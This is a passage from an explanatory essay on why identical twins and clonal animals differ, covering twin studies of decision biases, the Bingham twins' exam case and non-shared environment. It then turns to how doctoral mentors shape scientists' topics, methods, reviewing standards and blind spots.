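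In one question, the twins could accept or refuse a bet with an even chance of winning 2,500 kronor or losing 1,000. The bet gains 750 kronor on average, so people who refuse it are probably giving losses much more weight than gains. In another, the twins reported whether they had switched electricity or telephone provider since the old monopolies ended, and about half had not. The survey also tested for the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging two things together to be more likely than one of them alone.

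Cesarini and his colleagues found that these tendencies were moderately heritable and that growing up in the same home had little effect. Pinker puts the heritability of most of them at 20% to 30%, and the highest at 42%. When a shared home adds almost nothing, the correlation between identical twins is about equal to the heritability, so for most of these tendencies it would be about 0.2 to 0.3, and half that for fraternal twins. Identical twins' IQs are much more alike, even when they grow up apart.

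On a single question, a correlation this low makes little difference. Suppose people split evenly between yes and no, and the answer depends on an underlying tendency that follows a bell curve. Two people whose tendencies correlate at r will then give the same answer with probability

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

Strangers agree 50% of the time. At a correlation of 0.25, identical twins agree about 58% of the time.

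A smaller Japanese study gives the correlations directly. Shikishima, Hiraishi and colleagues (2015), in *Genetic Factors of Individual Differences in Decision Making in Economic Behavior*, gave 1,199 adult twins a famous pair of choices, the Allais problem. In its original form, the first choice is between

- A: one million dollars for certain
- B: an 89% chance of one million, a 10% chance of five million and a 1% chance of nothing

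The second choice is between

- C: an 11% chance of one million, otherwise nothing
- D: a 10% chance of five million, otherwise nothing

Removing an 89% chance of one million from both A and B leaves C and D. Under the standard economic theory of choice, someone who prefers A should therefore prefer C, and someone who prefers B should prefer D. But 49% of the Japanese twins chose A and then D, the most common response. Another 26% chose B and D, the options with the higher average winnings.

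| Pair of choices | Correlation, identical twins | Correlation, fraternal twins | Genetic share (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and D | 0.24 | 0.12 | 23% (8–37%) |
| B and D | 0.35 | 0.18 | 36% (19–51%) |

These correlations also describe an underlying tendency. If one identical twin chose B and D, the other would do so about 42% of the time, compared with 26% for a stranger.

The twins differed partly because people don't answer such questions consistently. When 174 of the participants took the test again four months later, their answers matched at a rate of only 0.68. Shikishima and colleagues estimate that without this inconsistency, genes would account for more than half of the variation in choosing A and D, and more than two-thirds for B and D. These estimates look too high, because the usual correction, which divides the genetic share by the reliability of the test, gives about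 34% and 53%.

Also, some of these responses may not be mistakes. A person may choose A and D because she would bitterly regret missing a guaranteed million, and staying with a telephone company may be worth it to avoid the trouble of switching. Twins who answer alike on such questions may simply have similar tastes.

When a question has a clear right answer, much of the likeness between identical twins seems to come from general ability. Timothy Bates, a psychologist at the University of Edinburgh, analysed Cognitive Reflection Test results from 1,570 people in an Australian twin study. In one of the test's questions, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, and the test-taker has to work out the price of the ball. The answer that comes to mind is 10 cents, but the right answer is 5. Bates found that resisting such answers was strongly heritable and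 that general intelligence explained nearly all of it, as reported in *Twin study suggests rationality and intelligence share the same genetic roots* (Dolan, 2025).

Twins who both fail the bat-and-ball question will probably both answer 10 cents, but so will most strangers who fail it. Genes seem to affect whether a person falls for this answer, but the wording of the question makes it obvious to everyone. A matching wrong answer is evidence that twins are especially alike only if strangers who miss the question usually give other answers.

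Twins may also differ in whether they notice their mistakes. A twin study by Xiaohong Wan of Beijing Normal University and his colleagues suggests that metacognition, the ability to judge one's own thinking, may depend more on environment than on genes (reported in Medical Xpress, 2024). If that is right, both twins could be drawn to the same wrong answer, but only one might stop to check it.

### The Bingham twins' exam

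Kayla and Kellie Bingham, identical twins at the Medical University of South Carolina, took a 307-question exam in May 2016. They gave the same answer to 296 of the questions, and 54 of those shared answers were wrong, according to Anchorage Daily News' *Great minds think alike* (2022).

According to CBS News' *Identical twin sisters were accused of cheating on a test*, a university honor council alleged that the twins had signalled to each other and passed notes. The council ruled that they had cheated, but the twins appealed successfully and then sued the university for defamation. A jury awarded them $750,000 each, according to Inside Higher Ed.

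The twins had sat at the same table, four or five feet apart, but Deseret News (2022) reports that they couldn't see each other. Nancy Segal, the twin researcher who studied the separated Chinese twins, testified about the sisters' matched abilities. According to Cal State Fullerton, her university, she believes a school had wrongly accused identical twins before. The sisters had also earned identical scores on the SAT, the American college entrance test, and nearly identical scores on the entrance tests for medical and law school, according to Newser's *Med School Accuses Twins of Cheating, Must Pay $1.5M* (2022).

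Given that history, it is unsurprising that both twins got about 80% of the exam right, but their shared wrong answers are more interesting. Each twin missed between 54 and 65 questions. If two people each missed 60 of the 307 questions at random, they would have about 12 misses in common, while the Binghams had at least 54. Their error correlation was at least 0.89. By the effective-number formula, together they were worth at most 1.06 independent exam-takers.

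Some of this overlap would appear between any two classmates, because students tend to struggle with the same questions and exam writers choose wrong options that look plausible. Measuring how much was specific to the twins would require the same count for other pairs of students with similar scores, and ideally for fraternal twins who had also shared a home and courses. The Binghams' case is also subject to selection bias, because they became known for how alike their papers were, and newspapers don't report on twins for missing different questions.

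The case is good evidence that two people with the same genes, upbringing and courses can miss almost exactly the same questions. It doesn't show which of these made the sisters' answers alike, or how often other twins match so closely. The verdict doesn't settle either question, because the jury was deciding a defamation claim.

### Separated twins on the same puzzles

Twins who grew up apart and went to different schools would make a better test. The closest data are in *Genetic and environmental contributions to population group differences* (Rushton, Bons and colleagues, 2007), which analysed the Minnesota twins' results on 58 puzzles from the Raven test. In each puzzle, the person picks the piece that completes a pattern. The sample included 92 identical and 60 fraternal pairs, all raised apart. The paper's main argument is about differences between population groups, but the twin data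 can be considered separately.

For single puzzles, scored right or wrong, heritability averaged only 0.20, again partly because people are inconsistent. When 87 participants retook the test eight to twelve years later, the average correlation between their old and new results on the same puzzle was only 0.40.

Suppose 0.20 is also the correlation between identical twins on a typical puzzle. The twins got 31% of the puzzles wrong overall, so a stranger would miss a puzzle of average difficulty 31% of the time. If one twin missed it, the other would miss it about 45% of the time (0.31 + 0.20 × 0.69).

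Similar ability alone could produce this overlap. Suppose ability accounts for 30% of the differences in who solves a given puzzle, and separated twins' abilities correlate at 0.7. Their results on one puzzle would then correlate at 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.21, even if they shared no blind spots. Over 58 puzzles, influences other than ability would mostly cancel out, and the twins' total scores would correlate at about 0.67. Separated twins could therefore have very similar IQs while their specific mistakes overlapped no more than those of two equally able strangers.

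This example shows only that the data allow such a result. The 0.20 also can't be compared directly with the Binghams' 0.89, because the 0.20 describes many pairs on one puzzle at a time, while the 0.89 describes one pair across a whole exam.

A researcher could test whether separated twins share blind spots by counting the puzzles that both twins in a pair missed, then comparing that count with the count for pairs of unrelated people who had the same total scores. Checking how often both twins picked the same wrong piece would be even more informative. No published study appears to do either.

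### Creativity and ideas

Twin studies of creativity mostly measure how creative people are. Roeling, Willemsen and Boomsma (2016), in *Heritability of Working in a Creative Profession*, cite a review of ten early studies in which the average correlation was 0.61 for identical twins and 0.50 for fraternal twins. The small difference implies a heritability of only about 25%, with another 38% of the variation associated with the shared home. So a shared upbringing seems to matter more for creativity than for the decision biases.

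In later studies of adults, heritability was 26% for figural creativity (drawings and shapes), 61% for creative achievement and 83% for creative writing. These figures differ so much that "creativity" in these studies is probably several different traits.

Roeling and colleagues counted how many of 6,755 Dutch twins worked in dance, film, music, theatre, visual arts or writing, a group that included graphic designers, reporters and flower designers. The correlation for having such a job was 0.68 for identical twins and 0.40 for fraternal twins and other siblings. They estimated the heritability at 70%, but the estimate is imprecise because only 175 of the twins had such a job. When their model allowed for effects of the shared home, the genetic share could have been anywhere from 11% to 80%.

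Creative jobs are so rare that, even with a correlation of 0.68, most people whose identical twin has a creative job don't have one themselves. Their chance of having one is roughly three in ten, compared with about one in 40 for a stranger.

None of these correlations measures whether twins have the same ideas. A common test of divergent thinking, the ability to produce many different answers to an open question, asks for as many uses of a brick as possible. The score typically depends on how many uses a person lists and how unusual they are. Twins could get the same score without sharing any ideas, for example if one suggested grinding the brick into pigment and the other suggested heating it to warm a bed.

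Job titles are even less useful for judging whether twins have the same ideas. Roeling and colleagues illustrate their paper with portraits by David and Pieter Oyens, identical twins who were successful Dutch painters in the nineteenth century. The brothers would count as a perfect match for creative profession even if their paintings had looked nothing alike.

Twin researchers don't seem to have compared the ideas themselves, although the experiment would be easy. Identical twins would sit in separate rooms and answer the same open question, such as what a brick could be used for, and judges who didn't know who was related to whom would count the ideas each pair shared. The judges would also need to count the ideas that pairs of strangers shared, since many people would suggest using a brick as a doorstop.

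## Why do identical twins differ at all?

In the Minnesota study, identical twins raised together differed in personality about as much as those raised apart. If different homes were the main cause of these differences, the twins raised together should have been much more alike. The main cause must be something else, which also affects twins who have the same genes, parents and house, and usually the same school.

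### Splitting the differences into three parts

Twin researchers divide the variance of a trait into three shares, A, C and E, that add up to 1. A is the heritability. C, the shared environment, covers anything besides genes that makes relatives from one home alike. E, the non-shared environment, covers whatever makes them differ.

The twin correlations have the same form as those for separated twins, with C as the shared addition: r₁ = A + C for identical twins and r₂ = A/2 + C for fraternal twins. Solving for the three shares gives

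- A = 2(r₁ − r₂)
- C = 2r₂ − r₁
- E = 1 − r₁

*Fifty Years of Twin Studies* (Polderman, Benyamin and colleagues, 2015) provides correlations for these formulas. It combined nearly all the twin studies published between 1958 and 2012, which covered 17,804 traits and more than 14 million pairs, many of them counted more than once. For temperament and personality, the average correlation was 0.47 for identical twins and 0.23 for fraternal twins. So A is 2 × (0.47 − 0.23), or 0.48, C is 2 × 0.23 − 0.47, or −0.01, and E is 1 − 0.47, or 0.53. A share of variance can't be negative, so C is best read as zero. Slightly under half of the variation in personality is associated with genes, slightly over half is non-shared, and none is associated with the shared home.

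The same calculation for other traits gives this:

| Trait | Identical twins | Fraternal twins | A | C | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Height | 0.91 | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| Higher-level cognitive functions | 0.71 | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| Temperament and personality | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.48 | −0.01 | 0.53 |
| Depressive episodes | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.55 |
| All traits | 0.64 | 0.34 | 0.60 | 0.04 | 0.36 |

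For 69% of traits, Polderman and colleagues found correlations that fit a simple model in which genes account for all of the likeness between twins. The fit doesn't prove the model. Some genes have effects that depend on which other genes a person carries, which lowers the fraternal correlation relative to the identical one, while a shared home raises it. These influences could cancel out, and we couldn't tell from twin correlations alone. A, the estimated genetic share, would also come out too large if parents and teachers treat identical twins more alike than fraternal twins. But E doesn't depend on how the likeness divides between genes and home, because it is the amount by which identical twins fall short of matching.

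### What counts as non-shared

The name "non-shared environment" is misleading because E also includes measurement error. If a personality test has a reliability of 0.8, 20% of the variance in its scores is error. Measurement error then accounts for 0.20 of the 0.53 attributed to E, and real differences between the twins account for the other 0.33.

Some of E is certainly real. In *Nonshared environment*, Plomin (2022) cites research in which the non-shared part of adults' scores correlated at about 0.5 with the non-shared part of their scores five years later. Random test errors would not carry over in this way.

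An experience can also count as non-shared even if both twins had it. When parents divorce, one twin may become more anxious and the other more independent. Because the divorce made them less alike, its effect is counted in E. Turkheimer stresses this distinction in *Three Laws of Behavior Genetics and What They Mean* (2000). Parents may therefore still influence their children when C is zero, but that influence doesn't make the children more alike.

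### The search for causes

In 1987, the psychologists Robert Plomin and Denise Daniels asked why children in the same family are so different. They proposed that the cause is measurable differences in the children's experiences, including their friends, their teachers and how their parents treat them.

To test this for parenting, a researcher must show that parents treat their children differently, that this difference is linked to how the children turn out, and that the link remains after allowing for genes. Allowing for genes is essential because a parent may be stricter with a child who was more difficult to begin with. Identical twins make this easier because inherited differences can't explain why a parent treated them differently.

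Turkheimer and Waldron (2000), in *Nonshared Environment*, reviewed 43 studies that had measured differences between siblings' environments and related them to differences in outcome. Non-shared environment as a whole accounted for 50% or more of the variance in behaviour, but the measured environmental differences typically accounted for less than 2%.

On a personality scale with a standard deviation of 10, the gap formula gives an average difference of 8.2 points between identical twins whose scores correlate at 0.47. Removing a cause that explains 2% of the variance would reduce that difference only to 8.1 points.

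Later studies did no better at finding these causes. According to Plomin, a ten-year project with 700 families reached much the same conclusion. A recent analysis followed 4,000 pairs of twins from preschool to adulthood. Everything parents had reported about the twins' surroundings up to adolescence together predicted 0.2% of the non-shared variance in the behaviour problems that the twins reported at 21. Some studies find stronger links, but usually when one parent rated both their own parenting and the child's behaviour at the same time. The links disappear when different people do the two ratings or when years pass between them.

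An event can have a large effect on a few people and still explain little of the variance in a trait. If an accident happens to one person in a hundred and shifts a trait by a full standard deviation, it explains only about 1% of the variance. Many such events could add up. In one study that Plomin describes, researchers looked for them by interviewing pairs of identical twins in which only one twin had ever had major depression. Only one pair traced the difference to a single event, a motorcycle accident in adolescence. The interviewers had expected more such cases.

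Thousands of small experiences could still add up to the differences between identical twins, even if single large ones don't explain them, much as thousands of genes with tiny effects add up to high heritability. Plomin takes this possibility seriously but points out that it will be hard to test. Geneticists have a finite list of DNA differences to search through, and most of the effects of those differences add together. Nobody has a list of all experiences, and the effect of one may depend on many others.

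Plomin and Daniels had mentioned a "gloomy prospect", that the important influences might be accidents and other unsystematic events that researchers could never identify. Turkheimer concluded in 2000 that "the gloomy prospect is true". Plomin now largely agrees, and thinks some of the causes may be random processes inside the body rather than events. His review is mainly about mental health problems, and he says cognitive ability is a more complicated case.

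### Identical animals in nearly identical surroundings

Twin studies can't separate experiences that nobody measured from developmental noise, the chance events in growth that make genetically identical organisms differ even in the same surroundings. Such events certainly occur. Identical twins differ by about five mutations, on average, that arose early in their development. They are also surprisingly unlike in the chemical tags that help to switch genes on and off, with an average correlation of only 0.14, although experience affects these tags too. (A copied AI model starts with finished weights and doesn't grow at all, a difference that a later section takes up.)

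Animal experiments can hold both genes and surroundings nearly constant. In 2013, Freund and colleagues reported on genetically identical mice that lived together in one large enclosure. The mice differed in how much they explored, and the differences grew as they got older. They also differed in how many new neurons they had in the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory and navigation that keeps producing neurons in adult mice. According to *What Is Adult Hippocampal Neurogenesis Good for?*, a later review, the way each mouse roamed explained 20% of this variation in new neurons. It is still unknown whether the neurons helped cause the differences in behaviour.

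*Individual behavioral trajectories shape whole-brain connectivity in mice* (2023) reports how 38 genetically identical female mice, fitted with radio tags, moved around a shared enclosure over 12 weeks. The researchers measured roaming entropy, which is high when a mouse spreads its time evenly over the enclosure and low when it keeps to a few places. Some mice kept roaming at the same level, while others roamed less and less. The researchers compared 15 of each kind, leaving out two mice that fell in between and six that roamed more over time. Leaving out these eight makes the two groups look more distinct than they are, but the mice as a whole did come to differ more in how they roamed.

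A more stimulating enclosure also seems to make animals differ more from one another. Körholz, Zocher and colleagues (2018), in *Selective increases in inter-individual variability in response to environmental enrichment*, compared 40 genetically identical female mice in an enriched enclosure with 40 in standard cages. After three months, the enriched group varied more on some measures but not others. These mice all had the same opportunities, but with more places to go, each could build up a different history.

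The mice also lived together. In the 2018 study *Social interactions impact on the dopaminergic system and drive individuality*, 18 genetically identical mice gradually came to differ in where they spent their time and how much of it they spent alone. A group can push its members into different roles, with one mouse dominant and another avoiding it. In that case, the mice don't really have identical surroundings, because each one's surroundings include all the others.

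### Fish that grew up alone

In *Behavioural individuality in clonal fish arises despite near-identical rearing conditions*, Bierbach, Laskowski and Wolf (2017) removed this problem by studying the Amazon molly, a small freshwater fish. The species is entirely female, and each mother gives birth to clones of herself. The young need no care, so researchers can isolate them on the day they are born.

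The team took 12 newborn fish from each brood. Four lived alone from birth, four spent their first 7 days with their sisters, and four spent their first 28 days with them. At seven weeks, each fish went into a bare circular tank four times, on alternate days, and a camera recorded how far it swam in five minutes. The final sample was 94 fish.

Lasting differences between individuals made up about 30% of the variation in swimming. Bierbach and colleagues call this share the repeatability, and it works like a twin correlation, except that it compares a fish with itself on another day. If only genes and surroundings mattered, a fish that had lived alone and swam far one day should have been no more likely than its sisters to swim far the next. Living with sisters made no clear difference to how much the fish varied. If anything, those that had done so for 28 days varied slightly less than the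 others. The clones also varied about as much as genetically mixed fish of a parent species that the team had tested in a similar way.

The surroundings were not identical. Four fish shared each tank, separated by sponge dividers that let water through, so each could smell its neighbours. Small differences in smell or food might have caused the fish to start developing differently.

Laskowski, Bierbach and colleagues (2022), in *The emergence and development of behavioral individuality in clonal fish*, put 26 newborn fish in separate tanks and photographed each one every three seconds, 11 hours a day, for its first 70 days. The fish already differed on day one, when repeatability from hour to hour was 0.65. One day's data is weak evidence of lasting differences, since a fish might be sluggish all day for some temporary reason, but fish that were fast in the first week still tended to be fast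 in the tenth, and the gaps between individuals had widened by then. Neither a fish's body size nor which of the eight mothers it had explained the differences.

These differences probably began before birth because they appeared so early. However, the fish spent some hours with their mothers and sisters before the researchers moved them, so early experience remains a possible cause. Conditions in the womb are another. Plomin cites an older mouse experiment in which researchers split embryos to create identical twins and implanted each pair in either one foster mother or two. The twins were equally alike either way, which suggests that chance inside the embryo matters more than the womb around it.

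Early care can still matter in species whose young need it. *Natural variations in maternal behavior shape anxiety and hippocampal neurogenesis in offspring* (2026) found that among genetically identical mice, differences in mothers' behaviour correlated with differences in their pups' behaviour. The researchers suggest that pups whose mothers are often away may leave the nest more and have more varied experiences. This doesn't apply to the fish, which received no parental care.

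Genetically identical fruit flies also show lasting individual differences, such as whether a fly tends to turn left or right, according to *Reproductive individuality of clonal fish raised in near-identical environments*. So the result doesn't depend on one unusual species. But swimming speed is very different from human personality, and we can't tell from these experiments how much of the 0.53 in people is developmental noise. They show only that genetically identical organisms can develop lasting differences even when a careful researcher could find no difference in their surroundings.

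### Differences that grow and differences that shrink

A small difference can reinforce itself and grow. If one of two identical mice happens to explore a little further on its first night and finds food, it will be more inclined to explore the next night and will get better at it. Meanwhile, the other stays near the nest and remains nervous of open space. Bierbach and colleagues suggest that such feedback loops could cause lasting differences in behavior between nearly identical animals.

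Identical twins often choose similar surroundings, which can make separated twins more alike again. For example, both twins may ask for books, whatever home they grow up in.

A simple model covers both cases. Let d be the difference between two twins, and suppose that in each period it is multiplied by some number m and then changed by new accidents:

next d = m × d + new accidents

If m is 1.1, an early difference of one point grows to 2.6 points after ten periods, even without further accidents. If m is 0.8, it shrinks to about a tenth of a point, but the twins never become identical because new accidents keep happening. In the long run, the standard deviation of the difference between them is 1.67 times that of a single period's accidents.

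The widening gaps between the clonal fish suggest a feedback loop, with m above 1, but the fish could also have differed from birth in how their speed would change with age. For IQ in children, m seems to be below 1, since Segal's young separated twins became more alike as they grew older. That can't be a general rule, because Polderman and colleagues compared age groups across all traits and found that identical twins were less alike after adolescence than before it. The age groups were mostly different people in different studies, but the samples were very large.

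Twins who have grown apart become more alike again when they make choices based on dispositions they inherited, but they grow further apart when one of them makes choices based on something that happened only to her by chance, such as a friendship, an injury or an early success. Turkheimer makes a similar point about development in general, that the surroundings people encounter next depend on what they have already become.

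### Predicting which way twins will diverge

The 2% figure gives a rough idea of the chances of making identical twins differ in a particular way by giving them different experiences. If a difference in experience explains 2% of the variance in a personality trait, it explains about 4% of the variance within pairs of identical twins. Someone who knew which twin had had more of the experience, and whether it usually raises or lowers the trait, could pick the twin with the higher score about 56% of the time. With the parents' reports from the study of 4,000 pairs, the figure for behaviour problems would be about 51%, barely better than chance.

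Deliberate treatment could do better than these figures suggest, because they describe the differences that ordinary families happen to produce. They also don't capture anything that affects everyone equally. If a new reading programme raised every child's score by five points, no twin correlation would change. And the figures apply to broad traits, not to specific ones such as which language a twin speaks. Raising one twin in France and the other in China would give them different first languages, as Segal's separated pairs with different first languages show. The gaps between twins with very different schooling suggest that large differences in education may also have fairly predictable effects on IQ.

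For personality and similar traits, different surroundings are neither necessary for identical organisms to diverge nor a reliable way to control how they do.

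## What do scientists take from their training?

Ordinary differences between homes and schools make identical twins differ in ways that researchers can hardly predict, whereas shared scientific training makes people more alike. A doctoral student spends years learning how one research group picks problems, runs experiments and argues about results, and usually ends up working rather like the group's leader.

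A student could take on a mentor's topics, methods, standards of judgement (what counts as good evidence or a sound argument) or blind spots (errors that nobody in the group notices). The evidence is strongest for topics. Most students start near their mentor's subjects and then move partly away from them. Mentors probably pass on methods too, but researchers have mostly inferred this from how students' careers turn out. As for standards, scientists in the same circles judge each other's work slightly more kindly than outsiders do. The evidence is weakest for blind spots, because nobody seems to have compared errors across training lineages.

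Students and mentors also choose each other, so two scientists may think alike because one trained the other or because they already thought alike when they met. Most studies of lineages can't separate these two explanations.

### Topics

The Academic Family Tree is an online database in which volunteers record who trained whom. *Intellectual synthesis in mentorship determines success in academic careers* (Liénard, Achakulvisut and colleagues, 2018) used it to assemble 18,856 trios in the life sciences, mostly in neuroscience. Each trio consisted of a trainee, their doctoral mentor, and their mentor during a postdoc, the temporary research job that often follows a doctorate.

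They measured similarity from the abstracts of each person's papers. The method counts the words in every abstract, gives more weight to words that few other abstracts contain, and condenses the counts into a list of 400 numbers. Averaging these lists over all of one person's papers gives a profile of what that person writes about. For two people with profiles u and v,

similarity = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

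The similarity measure is 1 when two people's profiles have the same mix of words and about 0 when the profiles have nothing in common. Liénard and colleagues left out papers that the two people had written together, since these would match automatically. The measure agrees fairly well with a cruder one, the overlap in the papers' keywords. The two correlated at 0.70 across 450,000 pairs of authors.

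A trainee's two mentors wrote on more similar subjects than two researchers picked at random, and their subjects were more similar if the mentors shared a recent academic ancestor. But the correlation between distance in the academic family tree and similarity was only −0.19. Distance therefore accounts for about 4% of the variation in similarity, and sharing an academic great-grandparent is very weak evidence that two scientists work on the same things.

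Trainees who went on to train others had stayed closer to both mentors' subjects than those who didn't, although their mentors had less in common with each other. (*A genealogical approach to academic success* (Wuestman, Frenken and Wanzenböck, 2020) suggests that a second supervisor also helps in mathematics and nearby fields.) About 60% of the trainees never trained anyone. If people whose interests differ from their mentors' leave research more often, the scientists who remain will resemble their mentors more than students in general do, even if training changed nobody's interests.

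In *Reproduction of Scientists*, Woo and Shibayama compared the dissertations of 78,102 students of 17,011 mentors in the United States with the papers each student's mentor had published over the previous decade or so, again leaving out joint papers. On a scale where 0 means the same content and 1 means nothing in common, the average distance was 0.71, which Woo and Shibayama call reasonably similar. The number is hard to interpret without a baseline, such as the distance between a dissertation and the papers of another professor in the same field.

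They also found, more usefully, that students whose mentors let dissertations stray further covered a wider range of topics over their whole careers, even after allowing for how many papers they wrote. This suggests that the breadth of a person's early work has a lasting influence. But these mentors may also attract students who were already adventurous.

*Exaptation* (Xing, Sun and colleagues, 2024) measured how far students move from their mentors' topics over their careers, using about half a million mentoring records in chemistry, neuroscience and physics. For each pair, it took all the papers by either person, linked any two that a later paper cited together, and treated each cluster of at least ten linked papers as a topic. In all three fields, students who worked only on new topics were the smallest group, compared with those who worked only on their mentor's topics and those who combined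 the two.

This result follows partly from the method. Joint papers stay in the network, so a student who has published with the mentor will almost always share at least one topic with them. The more informative finding is that students worked less on their mentor's main topics than on the mentor's side topics. The impact of students' work on entirely new topics also grew over their careers.

### Does it pay to stay close?

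Studies disagree about whether students do better by staying with their mentor's topics. In *Advisor–Advisee Research Overlap and Its Implications for Scientists’ Early-Career Performance*, Ding, Liu and colleagues followed 11,289 new biomedical professors whom 5,632 advisers had trained at American universities between 1985 and 2009. During their first ten years of independence, those whose research overlapped more with their adviser's won more grants, published more papers and received more citations. Their work scored no lower on disruptiveness, a measure of how far research changes the direction of a field.

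Yifang Ma, Satyam Mukherjee and Brian Uzzi reached nearly the opposite conclusion in 2020, after studying almost 40,000 scientists and over a million papers in biomedicine, chemistry, mathematics and physics. According to a summary of their results in the blog post *What does a great mentor actually give you?* (2026), the most successful students worked on original topics and wrote only a small fraction of their papers with their mentor.

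The two teams measured different kinds of success. Ding and colleagues counted grants and papers early in a career, when a new professor benefits from knowing a subject well. Ma and colleagues looked at major prizes, membership of the National Academy of Sciences and scientific stardom, which presumably depend more on having a subject of one's own. Xing and colleagues' findings are consistent with both results. Over long careers, students whose topics differed moderately from their mentor's received more citations than those whose topics were very similar or very different. In chemistry and neuroscience, writing papers with the mentor in the first five years was associated with greater eventual impact, but continuing to do so later was associated with less.

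Xing and colleagues point out that they studied only people with long careers, so they can't say how many students tried to become independent and had to leave science. The advice to move away from the mentor may therefore look better than it is. The studies agree fairly well, though, on what students inherit. Students tend to begin with the mentor's topics, and how much they keep varies widely.

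### Methods and craft

If successful students leave their mentor's topics, a good mentor must be giving them something else. Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi think it is tacit knowledge, which is know-how that people learn by working beside someone and find hard to write down.

Ma and his colleagues grouped mentors who had similar records and reputations and who attracted students of similar talent. In each group, one mentor later won a prize. They compared only students who had trained before the prize, so its fame couldn't have attracted them. The future prizewinners' students were two to four times as likely as the other mentors' students to win a major prize, enter the National Academy or become stars. Ma and his colleagues concluded that the prizewinners were already skilled at doing and presenting important research, and that their students learned this skill from them.

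Roberta Sinatra, who studies scientific careers and wasn't on the team, told Chemistry World that the careful controls made her believe that mentors pass on hidden know-how. In Kellogg Insight, Uzzi said he worried that remote work during the Covid pandemic would hurt students, because people pass on this know-how best face to face.

Nobody measured the know-how. Researchers inferred it from a gap in prizes that remains after matching, and other explanations are possible. Researchers can match only on what they can see, and the future prizewinners may have been better at spotting promising students. The mentors' fame could also have helped later, even though it came after the training. A mentor who has since won a major prize writes more persuasive letters and may nominate former students for prizes, which would raise the students' chances without any transfer of skill.

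Ding and colleagues tried to separate the effect of an adviser's skill from that of the adviser's status. If reputation explained the benefit to students, overlap with a famous adviser's research should have mattered more than overlap with an obscure adviser's. They compared advisers of different status and fields at different stages of maturity, and concluded that the benefit came mainly from tacit knowledge. A student who stays near the adviser's subject can use more of what the adviser knows how to do. The finding supports the account of Ma and his colleagues, but both studies rely on career outcomes.

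A more direct study would check which techniques students use after they leave, and whether they analyse data as their mentor did. It would still have to account for scientists sorting themselves by method. *The Social Structure of Consensus in Scientific Review* (Teplitskiy, Acuna and colleagues, 2018) cites an analysis of millions of biomedical papers in which similar preferences about methods best predicted who would collaborate with whom. It also cites older sociological studies which found that written descriptions are usually not enough to spread a complex method. If so, a scientist who uses a difficult technique has often worked with somebody who already knew it, and training must pass on at least these techniques.

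### Standards of judgement

Teplitskiy and colleagues studied peer review, in which scientists judge one another's papers before publication. They had the files on 7,981 neuroscience manuscripts submitted to the journal *PLOS ONE* in 2011 and 2012. Unlike most journals, *PLOS ONE* asks its reviewers only whether the science is valid, not whether the paper is new or important.

The team counted the steps between each reviewer and the manuscript's nearest author in the network of co-authors. A reviewer who had written a paper with one of the authors was at distance 1, a co-author's co-author was at distance 2, and everyone else was at distance 3 or more. The team scored the reviewers' recommendations from 1 for "reject" to 4 for "accept".

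Close reviewers might simply receive better manuscripts. To remove this possibility, the team compared reviewers of the same manuscript. Leaving out a few controls, the model is

score = quality of the manuscript + β × distance + everything else

Subtracting one reviewer's score from another's for the same manuscript cancels out the manuscript's quality. Each step closer a reviewer was to the author added an estimated 0.11 points or so to the score. The team estimated that co-authors would recommend rejection 7.1% of the time and the most distant reviewers 20.4%.

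Teplitskiy and colleagues think that a shared outlook explains more of this than favouritism towards friends does, and they give several reasons. *PLOS ONE* accepts about 70% of submissions and has no fixed number of places, so reviewers gain little by helping a friend or blocking a rival. Experiments that hide authors' names from reviewers have not consistently changed the results. The pattern also continues among people who have little reason to do each other favours. Compared with co-authors, reviewers at distance 2 scored manuscripts 0.14 points lower and those at distance 3 or more scored them 0.23 points lower. The second drop, of 0.09, is statistically indistinguishable from the first. If favouritism were the cause, most of the difference should have appeared between co-authors and reviewers at distance 2.

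The last argument is the best, though Teplitskiy and colleagues call the whole case only suggestive. Reviewers may still be lenient toward a friend of a friend. Authors could also suggest reviewers at the time, and they had suggested more than half of the co-authors who reviewed their papers. Presumably they named people they expected to like their work. The comparison controls for a reviewer's prominence and number of co-authors, but not for whether the author suggested the reviewer, so some of the apparent effect of closeness may come from authors picking their most sympathetic colleagues.

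The effect is also small. Closeness and the controls together explain less than 1% of the variation among scores for the same manuscript, and reviewers in general barely agreed with each other. Co-authorship doesn't imply shared training, either. The average reviewer had 99 co-authors in the network, and only a few of them could have been the reviewer's mentors or students.

Case studies show more clearly how experience can affect scientists' standards. Teplitskiy and colleagues describe research on continental drift, the theory that continents move, which geologists were slow to accept. The evidence was widely known, but how much geologists trusted it depended on which part of the world they had studied. Mentors could pass this kind of difference on to their students, though in this case it seems to have come from each geologist's own field work.

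### Blind spots

A shared blind spot is harder to detect than a shared topic, because detecting it requires knowing the right answer, and in most of science nobody knows that yet. Danchev, Rzhetsky and Evans (2018), in *Centralized "big science" communities more likely generate non-replicable results*, found a way around this problem for one kind of claim, that a particular drug affects a particular gene.

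They collected 51,292 such claims from published papers and compared them with the results of LINCS L1000, a large American programme that exposes human cells to thousands of drugs and automatically measures how the activity of many genes changes. These experiments tested drugs and genes in bulk and were not designed to confirm any particular paper. Their results could therefore serve as a replication, a repeat of an experiment to see whether its result holds, for far more claims than anyone could practically test one at a time.

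Claims that had appeared only once agreed with the experiments 19% more often than expected by chance, and widely supported claims 45% more often. If a random claim had an even chance of agreeing, these figures would mean success rates of about 60% and 73%. Agreement among scientists was therefore some evidence that a claim would replicate. But even widely supported claims were less likely to replicate when the supporting papers came from a centralised community, in which the same people appeared on many of the papers. Claims from separate teams that used more varied methods were the most likely to replicate.

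This is what correlated errors would produce. If five papers depend on the same contaminated chemical, they can all be wrong, and a reader who sees only their matching conclusions can't tell them from five independent confirmations.

The result is only indirect evidence about training lineages. Danchev and colleagues grouped scientists by collaboration, and collaborators may have trained in quite different places. Even without an inherited way of thinking, an overlapping group may repeat a false claim because its members share data, depend on the same senior figure or don't want to contradict a friend.

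The test could also favour some claims over others. A drug may affect a gene in the brain but not in the cells that the programme used, and a centralised community may specialise in such effects. To show that students inherit blind spots, researchers would need to find that students share errors with their mentor more often than with equally able scientists who work on the same problem with the same equipment. Twin research also lacks this kind of comparison.

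### Training or selection?

Separated twins didn't choose their adoptive parents. Students do choose their mentors, which makes their likeness much harder to interpret.

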